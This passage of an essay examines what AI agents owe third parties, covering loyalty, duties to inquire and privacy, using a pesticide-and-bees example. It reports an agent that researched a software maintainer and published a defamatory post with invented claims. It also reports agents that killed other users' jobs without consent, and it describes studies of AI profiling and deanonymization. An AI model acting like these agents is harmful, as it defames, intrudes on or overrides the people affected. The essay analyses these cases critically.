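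An experiment reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) suggests that agents without a division of duties can collide even when they are well informed about what is needed. Nine agents each chose whether to send a job to service A, send it to service B, or wait. A group could complete at most eight jobs, which took at least six requests to A and two to B. Even when the agents shared a record of what had succeeded, groups built on each of five models left some of this capacity unused. The researchers then gave the agents random numbers, either the same number for the whole group or a different one for each agent. In two of the models, OpenAI's Sol and Google's Gemini, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate either way, but the groups did markedly better with different numbers.

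The likely reason is that agents with identical information tend to favor the same service at the same moment, overloading it and leaving the other idle, even if each agent chooses sensibly on average. The crowd on the beach has a similar problem, even though everyone can see the swimmer. Different numbers helped because they made the agents behave differently, and assigning duties does the same thing deliberately.

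Answerability and reliance matter because users need to know that an agent will do what they ask. If an agent asked to book the 9:00 train might stop halfway to help somebody with a more pressing problem, the user has to check its work or make the booking herself, and she loses most of the benefit of using it. Every other user would lose the same benefit, including those with pressing problems.

Goodin acknowledges that assigning duties to some people can also excuse everyone else from acting. He mentions the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, when onlookers supposedly did nothing because they thought it was a job for the police. (Later researchers found the familiar version of that story badly exaggerated.) Goodin proposes adding back-up responsibilities, which settle who must act when the person with the job fails to do it.

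### People without an advocate

Advocacy works differently from the other surviving reasons. Goodin thinks a government may press its own citizens' claims only on the presumption that everyone else also has a protector. If they do, a system in which each government pleads for its own people can serve everybody. Refugees and stateless people have no such protector. Goodin compares them to a hospital patient who isn't on any doctor's list and so becomes the responsibility of the whole medical staff. He argues that it would therefore be wrong for a government to press its citizens' claims strongly at the expense of people who have nobody to speak for them.

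The neighbour who keeps bees is in the same position as the unlisted patient. When the user's agent orders pesticide, the user and the seller each have a representative, but nobody represents the neighbour, who does not know about the order. An agent haggling with the seller can reasonably leave the seller's interests to the seller, but it cannot set aside the neighbour's interests on the grounds that someone else is looking after them. This does not oblige the agent to become her advocate.

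On Goodin's account, loyalty is also not absolute. He thinks special duties get all their moral force from general duties, so general duties can override them at the margins or in exceptional circumstances. If a lifeguard saw a child fall off a pier just outside her stretch of beach, and no one else was near, she would be wrong to stay in her chair.

### Harming strangers and failing to help them

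Loyalty to a principal is easier to defend when the alternative is helping a stranger than when the principal gains at the stranger's expense. Goodin finds this difference in international law, which he takes as a rough guide to what people think they owe outsiders. To his surprise, it requires governments to treat foreigners better than their own citizens in several respects. A government may dam a river that lies wholly within its borders, even if this disadvantages its own citizens downstream, but it may not dam one that flows into another country and harm the people there. It may allow a factory to emit fumes that damage its citizens' property, but not if the fumes drift across the border. The pattern is reversed for benefits. A government must meet its own citizens' basic needs, but without a treaty it has no legal duty to do so for people abroad.

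Insiders share the benefits and burdens of an arrangement with each other but have no duty to share either with outsiders. Goodin thinks his own model supports roughly this pattern. On that model, a government wrongs other countries' citizens if it injures them, but promoting their interests is ordinarily their own government's job.

Spray that drifts over a garden fence harms other people as the factory fumes do, on a smaller scale. The user can choose to pay $15 more or put up with greenfly because it is her garden, but the neighbour hasn't agreed to anything and doesn't benefit from the spraying. The user's claim to her agent's loyalty covers only what she was entitled to do herself, and she was never entitled to save $15 by killing someone else's bees.

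This suggests a more precise version of the argument from cheap information. The agent always had a duty not to harm the neighbour, but it couldn't fulfil that duty without knowing about the hives. A quick search removes this obstacle, so the duty now has more practical effect. The agent's duty to help strangers, however, is limited mainly by the user's right to decide how to spend her money and by the usefulness of having someone who reliably does her errands, and a search changes neither.

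Suppose the agent checks the register and finds two hives next door. Loyalty still affects what it should do next. The user asked for the cheapest product, so the agent shouldn't quietly spend another $15 of her money on a safer one. It should tell her about the bees and explain that she could buy the safer product, or buy the cheap one and, if the label allows it, arrange with the neighbour to keep the hives closed while she sprays. If she says she will spray at noon and warn nobody, the agent should decline to place the order. She will probably be glad of the information, since she might have to pay for the dead colonies and would have to keep living next door to their owner. Much of the apparent conflict between her and the neighbour disappears once she knows about the hives.

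Suppose that during the same search the agent finds a post on a residents' page from a man three streets away. His boiler has failed, and he is $15 short of what he needs to repair it. The user's roses are doing fine, and she would not miss $15. The man needs it far more than she does, and the agent knows this as surely as Bloggs knows about the stranger. The agent should still not give him the money, because it belongs to the user and the agent's order does not make the man any worse off. The agent could mention the post to her in one sentence, but if it attached every local appeal to every receipt, she would soon stop reading them.

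The claim that easy access to information strengthens only the duty not to harm holds up reasonably well in these two cases, but it needs an exception for emergencies, when such access also creates a duty to help. If the agent read in the post that the man had collapsed and could not reach his phone, and saw that no one had replied, it should alert its user or the emergency services at once. Goodin starts from a general duty to save a drowning person when you alone can do so, and an agent may be the only one who can help because it has learned of the danger. Such emergencies are rare, because most people in need are not in immediate danger and most appeals have other readers.

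A consequentialist who gives no weight to the difference between harming and failing to help will find all this too easy. On that view, failing to prevent $15 worth of suffering from cold is as bad as killing $15 worth of bees. A consequentialist can still tell the agent to leave the user's money alone, because users would stop trusting agents that gave it away and much more good would be lost. But this argument depends on how users would react. If they turned out to like agents that donated their spare change, it would no longer support loyalty, while the argument from ownership would only require the agent to ask first.

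### How developers and policy bodies draw the line

Developers' documents on how their models should behave also distinguish the people a model serves from the people it must not harm. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a statement of intended values, *Claude's Constitution*. In it, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish Claude's principals, whose instructions it should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests it should weigh without acting on their behalf. They say that when the two conflict, Claude should act like a contractor who follows the client's wishes but keeps to the safety codes that protect other people.

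The contractor comparison illustrates loyalty within limits. He builds for his client even if the neighbors are poorer, but he doesn't let the client's wall fall on them. The sentence containing the comparison also tells Claude to act in whatever way is "most beneficial" when a user's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing. Read by itself, that phrase could require much more than following safety codes, but the contractor comparison and the rest of the document's emphasis on serving users make the narrower reading more plausible.

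Two further distinctions bear on the pesticide order. Askell and Carlsmith hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what it is told to do. They write that a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. They also treat harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that comes about through another person's free choice. The choice of pesticide would be the user's if she had named the product, but she specified only a low price and let the agent choose, so the order was only partly instructed. The agent's contribution to any harm is also indirect, because the user will do the spraying. But she doesn't know about the hives, so her choice to spray is less free than if she did, and some of the responsibility returns to the agent that could have found them.

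Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) includes a passage on negotiation, a kind of conflict in which both sides have someone acting for them. Claude is to be honest and considerate towards the other party "but without representing their interests in the negotiation". This is close to Goodin's view of advocates, but the passage does not cover people who are absent from the negotiation and will be worse off because of it.

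The contractor comparison also doesn't settle how hard Claude should look for third parties its work might harm. A builder can usually rely on the building code to cover what endangers the neighbours, but some codes require inquiry. In the United States, excavators must notify a call centre before they dig so that utility companies can mark their buried pipes. Consulting a hive register before ordering insecticide is a similar precaution. Anthropic warns Claude against refusing reasonable requests over highly unlikely harms and against checking in more than necessary during simple tasks, so the agent has reason to search quietly and interrupt the user only if it finds something.

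OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The first of the revised document's five values is faithfulness to human intent, and another is minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and a further value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

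This is a smaller change than it may sound. In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) already asked models to control side effects, while telling them to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The most important word for a duty to inquire is "foreseeable". An agent can foresee from the label that the product kills bees, but it has to look to foresee the death of this neighbour's bees. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* is more directly relevant, as it describes agents that fill in the details of a task themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects", which is hard to do without first finding out whether there will be any.

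Policy researchers who call for loyal AI agents are mostly concerned with a different conflict. In *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) worry about agents that favour the companies behind them, such as an AI travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better ones. They propose a legal duty of loyalty with at least four obligations. A company would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence its agent, and make sure the agent did not steer users towards the company's own products against their interests. It could use the data the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agreed to more, and would need the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions. The duty would fall on the companies that develop and deploy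 agents, because software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. It would apply only within the task the user delegated.

All four obligations protect the user from the company. A company could meet all of them by selling an agent that never checked for hives, or one that always checked and was open with the user about the price of the safer product. So loyalty in this sense is compatible with concern for strangers but does not require it.

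Looser descriptions of loyalty can suggest a conflict where there need not be one. Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*, a report on an April 2025 workshop at Stanford Law School, gives the example of a man called Bob who asks his agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent would maximise Bob's benefit, whereas a disloyal one might recommend whichever manufacturer paid the highest commission. This standard is sensible for commissions, but as a general rule it would make an agent disloyal for pointing out that the cheaper pesticide kills the neighbour's bees. No one asks that much of human professionals, since even a lawyer, who owes a client loyalty, may not lie to the court for him.

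### When every user has a separate agent

When goods are scarce, it is harder to distinguish harming a stranger from failing to help one. If a user's agent takes the last appointment at a clinic, a sicker patient may have to wait. The agent has taken nothing that belonged to the patient, but the patient would have had the appointment if the agent had not acted. Whether this counts as harm depends on who was entitled to the slot under the clinic's rules. Where there are no such rules, Goodin hopes that everyone will do well enough as long as each person has an advocate.

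Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested something close to this hope. They built 77 scenarios in which several users wanted more from a shared resource than it could supply. In the first arrangement, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. In the second, the separate agents could not send messages. In the third, a single agent, the coordinator, received everyone's requests and served all the users. Most scenarios ran 20 times in each arrangement, on up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

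The scenarios had four settings. Between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Four programmers wanted their fixes merged into a shared codebase before a deadline. Urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, which could fit them in only by moving someone else. Groups ordered food or booked lodging together, and one member had a particular request. In the first two settings, the score was the value of the work completed as a share of the best achievable. In the clinic, it was the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time while the displaced patient got a new one.

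| Setting | Model | Separate agents that could communicate | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Merging code | Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| Merging code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 84.3% |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 74.2% |

With group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The user who made the request therefore did worse with separate agents, which counts against a possible defence of loyalty, that separate agents serve their own users better even if the group as a whole does worse.

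These numbers are evidence against the idea that giving everyone an advocate leads to a good result, but they don't show that the agents were too loyal. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen, so most agents in the larger groups didn't help their own users either. Paliskara and colleagues think the pattern is consistent with no agent taking responsibility for deciding which jobs should come first. Goodin's crowd on the beach would have the same problem if everyone waited for somebody else to dive in.

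Some agents had the opposite fault. The OpenAI and Alibaba models killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Another AI model judged whether users had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario. Someone who cares only about total value should therefore be less troubled by the interference than someone who thinks each user had a claim not to have their work destroyed.

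Missing information explains only part of why separate agents did worse than a coordinator. In half of the clinic scenarios, the facts that made a patient's case urgent arrived over several calls. GPT-5.6-sol's separate agents succeeded in 56.9% of these, compared with 92.6% for its coordinator. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the figures were 92.8% and 96.8%, so scattered information accounted for most of that model's gap. But Opus 5's separate agents did about 12 points worse than its coordinator even when each patient explained everything at once. When the facts were scattered, at least one agent had all of them by the end in 80% of the cases that Opus 5's agents missed, yet none booked the patient in time. The agents often offered a later day rather than displace a routine appointment.

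The remedies that worked left each user with a separate agent. In the computing setting, the researchers added a lead agent, similar to Goodin's lifeguard, that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. When they told it to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight users did better than the coordinator. In the clinic, they instructed every agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5's success rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above its coordinator's 84.3%. Loyal agents can evidently serve a group well if they share a rule about who comes first, or if someone has the job of applying one, but people whose agents meet by chance over a shared calendar may have neither.

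For group orders, the best remedy was to make the agents read their messages. Across four models, the special request had reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of them. The researchers reran runs in which Claude agents had failed, this time blocking checkout until the agent had opened its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the block.

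## The case against looking strangers up

A search that takes an agent three seconds may still harm the person it looks up. An agent that goes through a neighbour's social media to find out whether she keeps bees may also learn that she is ill and that her house will be empty in August. She could resent this even if the search saved her bees. If she would be right to, then inquiry can wrong the people it protects, even when it takes the agent almost no effort.

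### An agent that researched a stranger

In February 2026, an AI agent researched Scott Shambaugh for a purpose that had nothing to do with protecting anyone. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs in the Python programming language, with about 130 million downloads a month. According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent offered the project some code under the name MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run AI agents on the internet with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib accepts new code only if a human who understands it takes part.

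The agent replied with a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the wider internet for personal information, which it used to argue that he was "better than this". It also presented invented details as fact. In another post, the agent listed its lessons from the episode, including "Research is weaponizable". About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post.

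An agent can use information about a stranger to attack them as easily as to treat them with care. The agent in this case also researched the wrong thing. Shambaugh had written up the task as practice for new programmers, and Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the case on 12 February, notes that it was labelled "Good first issue". To find out why the project had turned down its code, the agent needed to read the project's rules and the discussion of the request, but it didn't need any information about Shambaugh's life.

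The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file, as Shambaugh reproduces it, included instructions to search for answers before asking anyone and not to back down when right. It also included an instruction not to leak private information, but no limit on whose information the agent could look up or why.

The case has limits as evidence. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of activity that continued day and night, which he considers good evidence of autonomy. Even so, this is one incident, and the agent wasn't checking whether its code would hurt anybody, so we can't infer how often a protective search turns into a hostile one.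 Much of the damage also came from publishing the accusations, while programmers routinely read a maintainer's public code history. And Shambaugh was unusually hard to expose because he had already removed his personal details from online data brokers' files.

In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the bioethicist Adam Schiavi responds to the case by proposing an "authority envelope" for every agent, setting out what it may do, to whom and with what data. A garden-shopping agent's envelope might allow it to search for hives near an address but not for a neighbour by name.

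### How much AI systems can find out about people

People have always been able to look up their neighbours, but most lacked the patience to do it thoroughly. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI has reduced the effort. They had AI systems and human experts profile 30 consenting computer scientists, given each person's name and employer.

| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Correct | Time |
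|---|---|---|---|
| System using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| System using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| System using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Chen and colleagues put the cost at under $3 a person. They chose academics partly for their long public record, so the same systems would probably find less about a typical neighbour. The error rates matter as much as the volume. At 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains about seven false statements, and the GPT-4.1 system would have produced about 21.

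Writing under a made-up name offers less protection than it used to. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News after removing the details that directly identified them. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 each. These users had openly linked their accounts to their real names, and Lermen and colleagues warn that such people are much easier to identify than most. In *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), the best systems identified 47% to 48% of the people behind 822 synthetic interviews based on real lives. Across six strong systems, only 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those proposed with high confidence. An agent that acts on its first guess about who wrote something could easily harm the wrong person.

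Some models can identify people without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 15,136 anonymous reviews of scientific papers, none of which had ever been public, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It named the reviewer of 55%. But Claude Opus 5.5 could not name the writer of any of 91 stories by authors unknown to it, so the risk falls mainly on people who have published a lot. Guesses about personal traits can be much weaker. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a model given only the advertisements people had received guessed their party preference correctly 42% of the time and their age group 41% of the time. Its accuracy on age was about twice that of a simple baseline, but still below half.

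An agent can also intrude without repeating anything it finds. When Wen and Li told models to protect privacy, the share of people the models named correctly fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already retrieved it. An agent may later disclose what it has retrieved. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents become more likely to treat sensitive details as shareable after seeing other agents disclose theirs.

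### Why public information is not free for every use

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains how someone can misuse public information. She holds that privacy means information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. A patient expects her doctor to describe her symptoms to a specialist but not to her employer. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features that must fit those norms: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it is sent. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), contextual integrity has become the standard framework for research on privacy in AI systems.

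Suppose the neighbour has listed her hives in a public register so that people who spray can avoid harming her bees. When the user's agent reads the entry, it uses the information as she intended. Now suppose she has posted a photo of the hives for her gardening friends. The agent might learn the same fact from the photo, but it would be a reader she didn't expect, with a different purpose. *Capable but Careless* (2026) summarises the theory as holding that norms govern who may receive information, in what form and for what purpose. The photo may also show her children or guests. *IDP-Bench* (2026) extends the theory to information that involves several people, any of whom might object.

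The theory gives less guidance where norms are unsettled, as they are for AI agents. Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people, who rated a profile combined from many sources as much more invasive than single facts. Their answers on whether investigating public information invades privacy at all ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". The sample is too small to represent everyone, but the pattern suggests that compiling a profile of the neighbour is harder to defend than reading one of her posts. Nissenbaum also allows new uses of information if they serve the purposes and values of a setting better than the old uses did. If beekeepers had set up the register to track disease, most would presumably still be glad for a gardener to consult it before spraying.

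The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, turns some of these expectations into law. Its rule of data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose they are used for. The duty to inquire is similarly limited to facts that could change the agent's decision. Under minimisation, the agent should also use a register instead of trawling through someone's posts when either would answer the question.

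The GDPR also generally requires an organisation that obtains data about someone from another source to tell that person what kind of data it has, why, and where it came from, within a month at the latest. Exceptions include cases where giving notice would take disproportionate effort. The regulation does not cover what people do purely for their own household, which probably includes the user's order for her garden. It can still cover companies that supply the means for such activities. Whether the company behind an agent is responsible for a particular search depends on how much the company decides about that search.

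A duty to notify people makes looking them up less worthwhile. The agent may need only seconds to read the neighbour's posts, but if it must then tell her that it read them to find out whether she kept bees, it could simply have asked her. Imagining that message is a useful test even where the law does not apply. A user who would be embarrassed to send it should doubt whether the search was proper.

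Information can also change after an agent finds it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish between retrieving information, drawing inferences from it, remembering it and acting on it, and hold that each step raises new questions about accuracy, legal basis and how long to keep it. An agent that retrieves a photo of hives may infer that the neighbour is at home on weekdays, and may keep that inference long after the spraying is over.

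### When not knowing keeps a decision fair

Sometimes an agent should not look even though the information would be relevant. Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel call choosing not to look deliberate ignorance, which they define as "the conscious individual or collective choice not to seek or use information" (quoted in Kornhauser, *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*). They are especially interested in cases where information is easy to get and seems valuable. One use they identify for deliberate ignorance is keeping decisions impartial.

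Some orchestras hold auditions behind a screen so that the judges can't see who is playing. In a double-blind drug trial, neither patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug. Kornhauser explains that telling people to disregard what they know isn't enough, because the evidence suggests that they try but don't fully succeed. He also gives the example of John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the institutions of a society without knowing their own place in it.

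Blind review of scientific papers works the same way. Reviewers don't know who wrote the paper, so a famous name can't sway them. An AI agent helping a reviewer could probably find the authors by searching for the title, and their record might be some evidence of quality. But knowing it could make the review worse, because neither reviewers nor language models use every fact correctly. Information that takes no effort to get is sure to be harmless only to a reasoner who does, and who cares only about getting the best expected result. Many people also think an unknown author is entitled to have her paper judged on its content, however good or bad papers by unknown authors are on average.

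Affected ignorance differs from a blind reviewer's ignorance, which protects the people subject to the decision. An agent that avoids the hive register saves its user $15 and puts the neighbour's hives at risk. People also avoid facts to spare themselves, but that doesn't justify ignorance in the way that protecting others does. In blind review, an editor still knows the authors' names and can keep a paper away from a reviewer with a conflict of interest, but nobody has that role when an agent orders pesticide.

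Models that recognise people's writing make this protection harder to maintain. Besides naming reviewers, Fable 5.2 named a co-author of 46% of recent papers on language processing. Desai and colleagues asked it to guess, so their results don't show that a model would think of the authors while reviewing, or that doing so would change its verdict. But forbidding such a model to search won't by itself stop it from recognising them.

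Kornhauser also argues that ignorance can preserve civility, since people who know too much about each other may quarrel. For example, a user whose agent tells her what her neighbour has posted about her hedge is unlikely to treat that neighbour better as a result.

### Inquiry into effects and inquiry into persons

A defender of the duty to inquire can reply that most useful searches are not about people. An agent can learn from the product label whether the pesticide kills bees and how long it stays dangerous, and from a forecast whether the wind will carry the spray over the fence. Both searches concern the effects of the order and reveal nothing about the neighbour. Similarly, an agent buying Samuel's potatoes should look into working conditions on the farm but doesn't need the labourers' names. Bob can test what leaves his factory before anyone looks at the townspeople's medical records.

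This reply removes much of the privacy objection but not all of it. A record of two hives at an address is also information about whoever lives there, and the GDPR counts information as personal if it relates to someone identifiable. Some effects also depend on the person, since dust that irritates one neighbour may send another to hospital. An agent can limit the intrusion by asking a yes-or-no question about a place, such as whether there are hives within reach of the spray, instead of asking who lives next door, which opens a much wider search.

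For the neighbour's bees, the agent has three ways of finding out.

| Method | What it can reveal about the bees | What else the agent may learn | The neighbour's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the public register | Whether anyone has listed hives nearby | Very little | She chose to list them |
| Asking her | Whether she has hives and could close them for a day | Whatever she decides to add | She knows about the question and can decline to answer |
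| Reading her posts | Perhaps a photo of hives, possibly an old one | Her health, family, travel and opinions | She doesn't know about the search |

Asking the neighbour gives the best information and treats her with the most respect, but it reveals the user's plans, so the agent needs the user's agreement first. Questions can also pile up. If forty households nearby each order five garden products a year and every agent asks, she receives 200 messages a year. The agent should therefore check the register first, and ask the neighbour when it lists hives or is too patchy to trust. The user may also already know the answer from years of watching the bees in her own flower beds.

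Reading the posts comes last because the agent cannot choose what it will find. The gain is also small, since on the earlier figures knowing about the hives was worth at most $9.25 to the user and the neighbour together. If the neighbour would pay more than that to keep a stranger's software out of her posts, the search does more harm than good, even if it costs the agent nothing.

These comparisons suggest an order of preference for an agent that suspects its task could harm someone:

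1. Study the act itself, using sources such as the label, the forecast and the safety data.
2. Consult records that people have made available for this purpose, searching by place where possible.
3. Ask the people who might be affected, or warn them, with the user's agreement.
4. If doubt remains, take precautions that would protect them anyway, such as spraying in the evening when bees have stopped flying.
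5. Search personal material only if there is specific evidence of grave harm and nothing else will prevent it. Look for the one fact that matters, keep nothing else, and tell the person afterwards.

Asking third parties before looking them up suits private individuals better than companies. A supplier suspected of using forced labour has a weaker claim to be left alone than a neighbour does, and may respond to questions with only a reassuring statement. Asking can also be dangerous when it would alert someone who is abusing another person.

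### A danger that only an intrusive search would reveal

A harder test of the order is a case where the decisive fact is private. Suppose a user asks her agent to book spray-foam insulation for her flat. During installation, the foam gives off chemicals called isocyanates, which can trigger severe asthma in people who are sensitive to them. The woman next door became sensitive while painting cars. She has told nobody in the building and has written about it only on a patients' forum, under a made-up name. An agent might be able to link that account to her for a few dollars.

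The agent can learn from the safety data sheet alone that the chemical puts some people at serious risk. No register lists these people, and most of them would be alarmed if one did. But the agent can draft a note for the user to put through every door, giving the date, naming the chemical and offering to fit the work around anyone who needs to be out. A neighbour with lung disease can then ask for another day without mentioning her illness. The agent can therefore protect her without the intrusive search it would have needed to discover that she was ill.

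A policy of searching would do worse in most cases. Suppose there are 10,000 such jobs, each with one neighbour, and one neighbour in a thousand is sensitive to the fumes, so ten people are at risk. If the searches succeeded as often as those of Lermen and colleagues did on unusually easy profiles, they would find six or seven of the ten. At $1 to $4 each, the searches would cost $10,000 to $40,000, and agents would have looked for private medical information about 9,990 people who are not sensitive to the fumes. Leaving a note at every door would cost much less, although some people would throw it away unread.

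If the neighbour does not reply, the agent should not treat her silence as agreement. It can suggest mineral wool, which doesn't give off isocyanates, or ask the installer to seal the shared vents and confirm that the fumes will stay out of her flat. If neither is possible, the work can wait until someone has spoken to her.

The last step matters when there is no time to wait and the evidence points to one person. Suppose the foam is already on the walls, and the user remembers that an ambulance once took the neighbour away after someone varnished the stairs. Nobody answers her door. The agent should tell the user to stop the work and call the emergency services. It may also search for a relative's number if that could help them reach her, but it doesn't need to read years of forum posts. The GDPR permits the use of health data to protect the life of someone who cannot give consent.

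The order would still fail if the data sheet omitted the danger, the neighbour was away when the note arrived and returned during the work, and only her forum posts could have warned the agent. A few seconds of reading would have saved her, and a critic is right to count that against the order. But the agent would have had no way of knowing whose posts to read. To protect people like her reliably, agents would have to read the posts of everyone who lives next to a building job, including people who joined a patients' forum so that their neighbours wouldn't find out about their illness.

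She could reduce the danger without accepting that. If she has an agent of her own, she could let it tell anyone planning work nearby whether the fumes would be dangerous at her address, and nothing else. Asking would then be about as easy as searching. A yes would reveal something, but she would have decided how much to reveal.

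## How much an agent must find out before it acts

An agent that reads only labels, forecasts and public registers avoids most of the harm that searching can do to people, but it still has to decide when to stop searching. A week's groceries might include thirty items. For each one, Samuel could ask who picked it, what the growers sprayed on it, how it travelled and where the packaging will end up. At five minutes per answer, finding all 120 would take him ten hours.

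Hartford argues that this kind of overload creates a dilemma. Samuel could learn in five minutes that prisoners are dying on a potato farm, so it seems fair to blame him for not checking. But the same reasoning applies to the other 119 questions, and nobody can spend ten hours a week investigating groceries. With a more bearable limit of half an hour, Samuel could answer six questions. If the potatoes were among the 114 he skipped, he would have an excuse, even though he could have learned the truth in five minutes. A duty strict enough for single cases is therefore far too demanding in total, and relaxing it to a level people could live with excuses them too easily in single cases.

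Hartford, like Vanderheiden, holds that people must try to discover which of their acts have victims, as well as inquire where they already suspect harm. This makes the problem larger, because Samuel cannot shorten his list to the potatoes when he doesn't yet know that they are the source of the harm.

### Five ways out that Hartford rejects

Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so a duty to inquire can require only what a person is able to find out. Hartford accepts this limit but thinks it changes little, because most of us could read much more about what we buy than we do. The limit excuses even less ignorance in an AI agent. Vanderheiden excuses some ignorance because people can process only so much information, and an agent can process far more. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, speculate that AI systems may therefore have greater obligations than humans to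 hold certain beliefs. They also note that AI systems take shortcuts, because considering every relevant case would use too much time and computing power.

The duty to inquire might instead give way to more important things. A doctor in the middle of an epidemic, for example, can leave her medical journals unread. Hartford asks how easily the duty gives way. If only a weightier moral duty can override it, hardly anything in an ordinary day qualifies, and Samuel should be reading about farms instead of watching football. If football is a good enough reason, Bob could use it to justify never testing his factory's waste. An AI agent gives up no leisure when it searches. It does use the user's money and patience, but a quick search in the background takes little of either.

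Hartford calls it "morally bankrupt" to require people to know only what is in the news, though in practice that is what they tend to keep up with. By that standard, nobody has an excuse for using a plastic straw after a well-publicised boycott, but someone who doesn't know what almond milk does to the environment might be forgiven. News coverage follows scandal and novelty, so it seldom includes suffering that goes on year after year. An agent has even less reason than a person to stop at the headlines, since it can look for an obscure inspection report about as quickly as for a famous boycott.

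Governments could also investigate on their citizens' behalf. If a state inspected farms and closed those that used forced labour, Samuel could buy his potatoes without checking how they were produced. Hartford thinks this might work in a state that pursued moral ends for their own sake, but few people live in one, and Samuel's own state was supplying the prisoners. Citizens of states like his have more to find out, because they also need to know what their governments do in their name.

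The company behind an AI agent can do part of this work. If it spends $1,000 investigating a pesticide that its agents will order a million times, the investigation adds a tenth of a cent to each order. Samuel could not have spread the cost this way. But users then depend on the company as citizens depend on the state, and a company that earns a commission on the cheap product has a reason not to investigate it.

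The last way to excuse someone's ignorance is to judge them by everything they know. We do something similar with charity, where a large gift to one good cause excuses a person from giving to others. Hartford doubts that many of us would excuse Samuel for the potatoes because he knew a lot about the endangered leopard toad and plastic particles in the sea. People are usually free to decline to give to a charity, but they are not free to contribute to brutality. We also couldn't tell whether Samuel knew enough without examining everything else he knew. An agent's logs might make that examination possible, but they wouldn't improve the excuse, because a neighbour whose bees have died has no reason to care that the agent looked into how to recycle the bottle.

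Hartford assumes throughout that a supposed duty isn't real if it demands too much. Joe Carlsmith's *Care and demandingness* questions this. A gruelling treatment doesn't make a diagnosis wrong, and the more morality resembles caring about things in the world, the less reason there is to expect a limit on what it requires. Samuel may have a duty to spend ten hours a week researching his groceries, but he would still need to know which questions to start with.

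### Whether an agent's capacity is a new way out

At a cent a question, an agent could answer all 120 questions for $1.20 while it filled the basket. The strict standard is therefore affordable for this list, and the dilemma largely disappears.

Other lists grow, however. The potato farm buys seed, fertiliser, fuel and labour, and each of its suppliers has suppliers. If every answer led to four new questions, the fifth round alone would contain about 30,000 questions and cost over $300, probably more than the groceries.

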